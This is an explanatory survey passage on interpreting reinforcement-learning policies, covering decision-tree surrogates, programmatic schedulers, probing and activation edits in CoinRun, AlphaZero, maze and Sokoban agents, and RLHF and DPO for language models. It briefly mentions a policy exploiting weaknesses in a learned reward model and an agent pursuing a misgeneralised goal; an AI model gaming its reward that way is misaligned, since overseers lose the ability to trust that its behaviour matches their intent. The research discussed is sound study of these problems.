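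Andrew Silva describes differentiable decision trees in the post *Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning (And How to Train Them)* (asilva9, 2020). On cart-pole, where the maximum score is 500, a neural network averaged 500 and the finished tree averaged 499. A tree fitted to 15 demonstrations from a trained network averaged about 60.

The ordinary tree's low score probably has more to do with the data than with ordinary trees in general, though Silva concludes that such trees perform very badly. Fifteen perfect demonstrations contain few states in which the pole is close to falling, so the tree has little from which to learn how to save it. Ringer and Tokic's ordinary tree, fitted to a much larger set of a network's decisions, scored 488.

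The learning method also affects which tree training finds. Silva used a row of four states in which the agent earns rewards in the two middle states and the run ends at either edge. The best tree has a single test, which moves the agent left if its position is above 2.5 and right otherwise. Silva calculated the training update for every threshold from 0 to 5. With Q-learning, the update is zero at five thresholds, only one of which is correct, so training can stop at a bad tree. With the policy gradient, the update is zero only very near 2.5.

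Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to work out the actions of a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network from given inputs, with the network's weights simplified to make the arithmetic easier. The participants were significantly faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as easier to understand. The study was small, but the result is expected given how many more calculations the network requires. It tested whether people can follow a policy step by step, which they may be able to do without knowing why its thresholds are where they are.

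### Policies written as programs

A program can express rules that would require many branches in a decision tree. In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues searched for short programs that drove a simulated racing car, using a trained network as a guide. The programs drove somewhat slower than the network on the training track, but they could drive on tracks where the network crashed.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply the idea to factories, where a scheduler has to decide which job each machine should do next. Their method, ProRL, needs no network as a guide. It makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version by trial runs, and keeps the best program. One of the programs it found reads:

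if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, use MWR

otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, use LOR

otherwise, use SPT

The three letters at the end of each line name a rule that factories already use. MWR gives priority to the job with the most work remaining, LOR to the job with the fewest operations remaining, and SPT to the shortest operation. The other abbreviations describe the factory's current state. AM is the share of machines available and AO the share of operations available, while LD, JD and ST measure how evenly the work is spread across machines and jobs.

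If all five quantities are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program uses MWR. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133, the second is 0.307, and the program switches to LOR. A factory manager can follow this calculation and edit the program, but the choice of −1.84 rather than −1 for the weight on ST is harder to explain.

Hu and colleagues report that ProRL outperformed the standard rules and neural-network schedulers on eight public sets of problems, even with only 100 training runs. On large problems, it came close to or beat a conventional solver that had an hour for each. ProRL chooses among five established rules instead of assigning jobs directly. This restriction keeps the programs short and suits scheduling, where experts have already found good rules. In a field without such rules, a designer would have to invent them first.

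### Does a good imitation explain the original?

A tree that replaces a network only has to perform well, but one meant to explain the network also has to make the same choices for the same reasons. Researchers usually measure fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance. Suppose a surrogate visits 100 states. A wrong action lowers the return by 0.1 in 90 of them and by 20 in the other 10. A surrogate that is wrong only in the 10 critical states has a fidelity of 90 per cent but lowers the return by 200. Another that is wrong in 60 of the ordinary states has a fidelity of 40 per cent but lowers the return by only 6. VIPER gives critical states more weight in training to prevent errors like those of the first surrogate.

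A method called SILVER starts from Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Suppose a policy pushes right with probability 0.5 given no information about the state, 0.7 given only the pole's angle, 0.6 given only the speed, and 0.9 given both. Adding the angle raises the probability by 0.2 if it is added before the speed and by 0.3 if it is added after, so the angle's Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The speed's value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.4.

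Peilang Li and colleagues, who introduced SILVER in 2025, computed these values for many states, looked for states on the border between two actions, and fitted a linear formula to them. Their method handled only two actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended it to Atari games by asking the network which action it would take in each border state. MsPacman's nine actions form 36 pairs, so they fitted each surrogate to just 36 states. One MsPacman surrogate chose the same action as its network in 82.9 per cent of states but scored poorly, while a tree for RoadRunner did so in only 54.7 per cent and scored higher than the original network.

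In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the border states and fitted surrogates to every state visited in 1,000 episodes. They kept Shapley values only to describe which features matter. The table gives each surrogate's return on LunarLander as a percentage of the return earned by the network it imitates. Logistic regression computes a separate weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, while linear regression predicts the action's number.

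| Training method of the network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C (an actor-critic method) | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities when they are only labels. If its prediction falls midway between action 1 (fire the left engine) and action 3 (fire the right engine), it chooses action 2, which fires the main engine. For the DQN network, the tree matched 78.0 per cent of the network's choices and logistic regression matched 73.0 per cent, yet logistic regression had a return more than four times as high. Qian and colleagues therefore use return as their main measure. Return is a sensible measure for choosing a replacement, but a surrogate with twice the network's return does not behave like the network, so it can't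 explain the network's weak performance.

Even a surrogate that matched the network's actions on every recorded state would not show why the network chose them. The cheating agent from the saliency experiment played almost exactly like the control agent. A tree given only the positions of the ball and paddle could imitate both equally well, but it would misdescribe the cheating agent's strategy. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to CoinRun's training levels couldn't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". A surrogate can be trusted only for the kinds of state in its data, and only if its inputs include whatever the network uses.

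The surrogate's inputs must also mean something to the reader. In LunarLander, one branch of a ReShap tree fires the main engine when the lander is falling faster than 0.1 and is not rotating quickly in one direction. In MsPacman, the corresponding tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes, and nobody knows what it represents. The printed trees also stop after three levels to fit on the page, but the reported returns come from the full trees.

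Both papers include user studies, with 30 participants in 2025 and 50 in 2026. Participants worked out which action a MsPacman tree would choose and rated their trust in it. This tests whether people can follow the tree, but again provides little evidence about whether they understand the network. The four questions printed in the 2026 paper give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features the 2025 tree tests. The worked example for the 2026 tree tests features 13, 7 and 11. The 2026 study therefore seems to concern the older tree, and it would be unwise to count it as evidence for the new method.

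### What readability costs

Results so far are mixed. Trees matched networks on cart-pole and Swimmer but lost about half the reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Kohler and colleagues found in 2025 that no single type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. More readable policies sometimes matched or outscored less readable ones.

A low score shows only that one method failed to find a good tree of a given size. Ringer and Tokic's limit of 1,024 leaves may have been too tight for HalfCheetah, and ORCAID's linear formulas suit HalfCheetah's continuous forces better than a fixed action in each leaf. Showing that readability must reduce performance would require a proof that no readable policy does as well, and nobody has given one for these tasks.

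For one class of problems there is a proof of the opposite. In Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, an agent moves one cell at a time on an unbounded grid with d dimensions. The maze has k obstacles, each a box with sides parallel to the axes. Every move costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. The theorem states that some optimal policy is a decision tree of depth

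O(log k + 2ᵈ)

with a linear test at each node. The O means that the depth is at most a constant times the expression in brackets, once that expression is large enough.

In two dimensions, the construction extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole plane and adds two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the plane into rectangles, each entirely free or entirely blocked. Mansour and colleagues prove that from any free cell, some shortest route to the goal goes through a corner of the rectangle containing that cell. The tree therefore only has to find the rectangle and choose a corner.

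To find the rectangle, the tree halves the possibilities with each test. With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 vertical lines, which make 202 columns, so eight tests can find the column and another eight the row. The tree then compares the corners by the total distance from the agent to the corner and from the corner to the goal. A corner 5 steps away and 9 from the goal, a total of 14, is better than one 3 steps away and 12 from the goal, a total of 15. Three comparisons pick the best of four corners. The agent can choose its route after about 20 tests, however large the maze is.

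The result also holds if every move fails with the same fixed probability and leaves the agent where it is, because this lengthens every route by the same factor on average. But the theorem guarantees a shallow tree only when there are few dimensions, because a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, which is 8 in three dimensions and more than a million in twenty. It also requires that the obstacles be boxes and that the agent's designer know the whole maze in advance.

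A shallow tree can still be enormous. With 100 obstacles, the lines create up to 202 × 202 = 40,804 rectangles, and the tree in the proof has at least one leaf for each. A person can trace a single decision in a few minutes but could not read the whole policy. The distances from the corners to the goal are calculated separately, so the tree shows which route is shortest but not why. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to compute one output, and whether this policy counts as interpretable depends on which of the two is used.

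Mansour and colleagues make a limited claim for their theorem. They note that nobody has found an interpretable policy that matches the best networks at Go, chess or Atari games, but that one may still exist.

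## Reading the inside of policy networks, 2020 to 2026

Even if no readable policy can replace a network, parts of the network may be readable. Researchers look for them in its activations, the numbers that its hidden units output as it runs. They need one set of tools to find out which quantities the activations contain, and another to test whether the network uses those quantities to choose its actions.

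### Probes and interventions

Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add the products and add a constant. In the pole-balancing controller, two units mixed the pole's angle with its turning speed. A linear probe can recover the angle as the controller's next layer does, by halving the sum of the two units' activations and subtracting a constant.

Researchers fit the probe's weights on some states and test the probe on others. A high score shows that the probe can recover the quantity from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the controller has a third unit that holds the cart's position and whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe can recover the position perfectly from that unit, even though the unit has no effect on the controller's actions.

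A probe can also detect something other than its target. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always next to the end wall, so a probe trained to detect the coin may be detecting the wall. In a game such as chess, the input already contains every fact about the position. Later layers can only make this information easier to read, so researchers compare each probe with one that reads the raw input.

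In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it runs and measure the effect on its output. Changing the controller's third unit has no effect. Adding 1 to both of the other units raises the encoded angle by 1 and leaves the encoded speed unchanged, so the controller should react as if the pole were leaning further. Correctly predicting that reaction is much better evidence than showing that a change disrupts the controller, because any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. For the same reason, careful researchers also test random changes of the same size.

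### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. The network has five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every position in an image. Its output is a stack of channels, each a grid of activations that maps where a certain pattern occurs.

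To find out what the channels detect, Hilton and colleagues divided the network's value estimate among the activations of one layer. Each activation's share is its size times the average slope of the estimate with respect to that activation as all the activations rise together from zero. For example, if the estimate is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, the slope for the first equals the second, which averages 1.5 as it rises from 0 to 3. The first activation's share is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second's is 3 × 1 = 3, and the two shares add up to the estimate, 6. Using only the final slopes, 3 and 2, would give 6 + 6 = 12.

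They then grouped the channels into a few features and looked at the parts of the screen that activated each one most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. This made it possible to understand some of the network's mistakes. Once, its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin.

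Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
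| Several or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Each edit caused the expected failures and few others, though collisions with enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.2 per cent of levels, more often than the edited network hit visible ones, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers tried repeating the edit but never achieved more than about 50 per cent blindness without harming other skills.

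The shares of the value estimate can also mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so a network could add one percentage point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The total would be about the same in training, but the wall's share would be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in the third layer, and only in networks trained on many levels. Two researchers judged how many of the features made sense in networks trained on different numbers of levels. The table shows their ratings, averaged over two networks for each number of levels.

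| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues suggest that training on more varied levels makes features more readable, because a network that can memorise its levels does not need to recognise objects. The readability ratings were subjective, though. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features readable and the other 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

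### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human games. The network estimates the value of a position and a probability for each move, and a search program uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network alone. These included more than a hundred specific features, such as whether a player has both bishops, and the chess program Stockfish 8's scores for things like king safety.

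They trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 main layers, at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty forced the probes to use only a few of them. They measured accuracy by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw input and probes to predict random numbers.

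Probes for Stockfish's overall score had a very low r² early in AlphaZero's training, but by 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts also started to be readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was changing quickly. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate grew more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead without the search program.

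Somewhat unexpectedly, probes for threats and some differences in material worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use these quantities for intermediate steps and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A study of the last layer alone would have missed them. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read in any layer.

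In 12 of the probe's largest errors, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search handles them separately. The probe had probably picked up information that AlphaZero's network needs but Stockfish's formula doesn't.

McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation, and explain why it is hard to change one concept at a time in a chess position. Suppose White can capture a black queen that is shielding its own king. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so an experimenter can't change one concept without changing the other. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but it may produce a combination of activations that no real position would, and the later layers may then compute nonsense.

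### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing for human concepts can't find ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a given position with several lines that it rejected. They looked for a concept vector, or set of weights on the network's activations, that scored the preferred line higher than the others at every step and used as few activations as possible.

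They checked the general approach on puzzles with known themes. Adding a theme's vector to the activations could make the network choose the right move more often, and more accurate vectors helped more. This intervention tested human themes but not the new concepts.

Most of the new vectors were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished version in under 20 per cent of the relevant positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that fit the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Together, the two filters would leave less than 2 per cent of the candidates.

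Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to a natural square. The grandmaster had moved it there immediately. The detour weakens the pawns around Black's king, which in one variation makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White several moves later.

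Across the four players, the percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. All four studied the solutions, so the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who only practised, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The results suggest that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples. They are weaker evidence that the players learned the specific concepts in the vectors, since nobody can write those concepts down to check.

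### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for their work on goal misgeneralisation. The network has 3.5 million parameters and learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner region of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork where the two routes part, predict which way it goes with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

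A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, but also something else.

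In a simpler edit, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, at a chosen point in one of the 11 channels. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a target, which was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At these averages, editing all 11 channels roughly doubles the chance of following a ten-step path exactly, from about 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, though the agent may also arrive after a detour.

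Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of locating it. The agent was also hard to steer to targets far from the route to the top right corner. In another experiment, the researchers computed how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time didn't make the agent more likely to. Mini and colleagues could thus predict the effects of some edits but not others.

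### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The maze channels show where the agent may be heading, but not how it will get there. The game Sokoban is better suited to looking for plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays Sokoban well. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in transition function and learns only from reward. It has a memory and runs its three layers three times before every move. Making it wait for a few steps at the start helps it solve more levels, so it may be using the extra computation to plan.

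Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network plans. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. Their network stores 32 numbers in each layer for every square of an 8 by 8 board. From a square's 32 numbers, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never", which makes five possible predictions and only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few for the probe to work out the solution to a puzzle by itself.

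The probes did far better than probes given the board directly. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate although the board hadn't changed. In some levels, the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are less systematic than the other results.

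For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by taking the long route. The table gives average success rates for five trained probes and five random ones.

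| Layer | Agent's route: trained / random | Box's route: trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

A control is necessary because random edits redirected the agent about 30 per cent of the time, and their results varied so much that some must have worked often. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random edits almost never succeeded. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

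Bush and colleagues also followed the network through its first 50 million training steps. It did not benefit reliably from waiting until the probes could read its plans well. This fits the idea that the extra time improves the plans.

### The planning procedure in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of how another DRC network builds its plans. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory by hand and found that they didn't need probes, because many channels directly show a path for one direction. If the "push right" channel is active at a square, the network's plan is to push a box right when it gets there. They counted 59 such path channels and 37 others, including 21 that they couldn't label.

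To test this division, they erased the channels' stored values at every step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current screen. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

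The kernels that connect these channels build the plan. Suppose a box is in cell 1 of an empty corridor and its target is cell 7, so the finished plan is to push right from each of cells 1 to 6. Kernels that read the screen start the path at both ends, and others extend it. In a simplified version that adds one cell at each end per pass, the "push right" channel develops like this:

| Pass | Active cells |
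|---|---|
| Start | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

The network would need five passes if it worked only forwards from the box. The kernels also contain part of a transition function, because shifting activity one cell to the right represents a push moving a box one cell to the right. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue a path straight ahead when possible.

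If cell 4 contains a wall, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels carry that value back towards the box and cancel the blocked path, which allows another to form. When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only the stronger one is active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and removed the kernels that cause this suppression, and both routes stayed active.

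This account also explains how the network comes to choose short routes. Every step reduces its reward by 0.1, but the activity in the path channels doesn't fall as a path gets longer. The network usually chooses a short path because the path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also predicted that stronger extension kernels would hold longer paths together. After they multiplied those kernels by 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level.

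Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier probes as "predictive, not causal" because the probes also give weight to channels that merely accompany the plan. Their own comparison supports this only in part. They edited the activations at 10,000 moments to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for editing along the box probe's weights. The gap was much wider for the agent's own movements, where editing the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and editing along the probe's weights 20.7 per cent. The probes' weights did capture a real cause of the agent's behaviour, but mixed it with other activity.

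### How far these methods reach

Training rewarded the Sokoban network only for its results, yet the network learned a procedure that people can follow and modify. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the result wasn't a fluke of one training run. Training can therefore produce readable calculations even though the objective doesn't require them.

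The design of these networks made them easier to interpret. A Sokoban channel has one activation for each square of the board, so researchers can view it as a map, whereas the 64 units in a hidden layer of the cart-pole network have no spatial arrangement. Hilton and colleagues changed their network to make it more readable. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to matter most, and it put the object detectors in one layer rather than several.

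The games also helped, because researchers already knew what to look for in a maze or a Sokoban level and could build new levels to test a guess. Chess is much more complex, and the evidence there comes mostly from probes, with no account of how the network calculates a move. Researchers can inspect 96 channels by hand, but hardly millions. Even in the small networks, some of the mechanism remained unexplained, so finding one cause of a behaviour doesn't rule out others. For example, the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after its buzzsaw feature was removed.

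Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a more ordinary Sokoban network without DRC's repeated passes. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment that isn't laid out on a grid.

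## Language models as policies, 2017 to 2026

A language model is a general-purpose neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities form a stochastic policy. Engineers first train the network to predict human-written text, and then often continue with reinforcement learning.

### The five parts in text generation

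*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines text generation as an MDP in the usual way, with each token as a separate action.

| Part | In text generation |
|---|---|
| States | The prompt and all the tokens written so far |
| Actions | The tokens in the model's vocabulary |
| Transition function | Append the chosen token, with probability 1 |
| Reward | Usually 0 until the answer ends, then a score for the whole answer |
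| Discount factor | Usually 1 |

The transition function is known exactly, so all the randomness comes from the policy. There are still far too many states for a table of values.

The Markov property holds for a language model because the state contains all the text so far. This also lets a reward express more goals. For example, it can compare the last sentence with the first. No Markov reward could express the cleaning robot's goal, because the robot's state left out what it had done in the previous room.

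Setting γ to 1 causes no difficulty, since every answer ends. A lower value would favour short answers. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. At γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 after 23,000 tokens would count as only 0.10 at the start. With γ = 1, the factor γᵗ that most policy gradient programs omit is also 1, so omitting it has no effect.

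### One choice or thousands

Researchers can also treat the same task as a single choice among complete answers, with the prompt as the context. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of this view is that the learner does not need to explore the transitions, because they are deterministic.

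The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, treating each token as an action gives every policy the same expected return as treating the whole answer as one action. Both descriptions also give the same policy gradient, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

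A language model's answer can be treated as a series of actions, one per token, or as a single action, and the choice affects how a learning method assigns credit. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. A good first step raises the chance to 0.9, and a slip in the last line reduces it to 0. An accurate critic gives the first step an advantage of 0.4 and the slip an advantage of −0.9. These add up to −0.5, the advantage of the whole answer. A method that treats the answer as one action gives −0.5 to every token, even those in the good first step. Such errors average out over many answers, but the method needs more answers to learn from.

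*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates the token-level view with PPO and its learned value function, and the whole-answer view with a newer method, GRPO. In both, the reward based on people's preferences still applies to the complete answer.

### Agents that use tools

A model that answers a question from its prompt can see its whole state, but an agent that searches the web or repairs software usually can't, because it has not read every page or file. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such agents with a POMDP, and ordinary training on human preferences as a single-step MDP.

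In their POMDP, an action is either plain text, which leaves the environment unchanged, or a command to a tool, which fetches information or changes something. An observation might be the output of a program the agent has just run. The reward can include partial credit for progress, and γ is below 1. They write the policy as a function of the latest observation. As with the workshop's test pieces, that may not be enough, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the policy depend on the full history of observations and actions.

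Credit assignment becomes harder as runs get longer. Zhang's 2026 survey cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the only reward comes at the end and every token receives the same advantage, one wrong command in the third turn lowers the probability of dozens of correct actions after it.

Zhang also proves that a text record may not show whether an action helped. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two versions of a web page an agent sees, and the record omits the version. The agent clicks the left button on version 1 and the right button on version 2, and always succeeds. If the left button works on both versions and the right button only on version 2, always clicking left would succeed twice as often as always clicking right. If the right button works on both and the left only on version 1, always clicking right would succeed twice as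 often. The records are identical in both cases, so an experimenter has to restore the same situation and try each button to find out which case holds.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A game supplies its own score, but no simple formula measures whether an answer is helpful. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour. A second network, now usually called a reward model, learned to predict these choices. With R₁ and R₂ for the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model is

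P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the two clips have total rewards of 3 and 2, the probability that a person prefers the first is 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random in 10 per cent of cases, which lowers the figure to 71 per cent. They didn't discount rewards within a clip, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens. Adding the same number to both totals doesn't change the probabilities, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward.

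The policy learned from the predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward would be hard to write by hand. Collecting comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

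In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. Zhang credits this work with establishing the standard approach for language models, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences and then use PPO to train the policy. The policy usually starts as a copy of a model already trained on good example answers.

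### Staying close to a reference model

The reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people have compared. A policy that moves far from them may find answers that score highly and are bad. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, π_ref, which is typically the policy's starting point:

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. KL is the same divergence that TRPO uses, and λ sets the weight of the penalty (unrelated to the λ in TD(λ)). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the answers varied, so that the policy doesn't settle on a single high-scoring answer.

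The best policy has a simple formula:

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π∗ into the objective, which becomes

λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π∗)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the unique best policy.

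Suppose there are two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, compared with 0.9 for the first, so the probability of the second answer that maximizes the objective is 0.74 / 1.64 ≈ 0.45. The table shows how the result depends on λ. The unchanged reference model has an objective value of 0.1 in every row.

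| λ | Best probability of the second answer | Objective at that probability | Objective if the policy always gives the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The optimal policy is random even though the model sees its whole state. The theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal requires rewards fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply here, where the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. If the reference model gave both answers the same probability, the penalty would have the same effect as soft actor-critic's entropy term. An answer the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

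The formula can also be reversed to find the reward from the policy. At λ = 0.5, the second answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.45 and the first's falls from 0.9 to 0.55. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 1.51 for the second answer and −0.49 for the first. The difference between these logarithms, multiplied by λ, is 0.5 × (1.51 + 0.49) = 1, which is the original difference in reward. Z(x) cancels out in the subtraction. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) use this to train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

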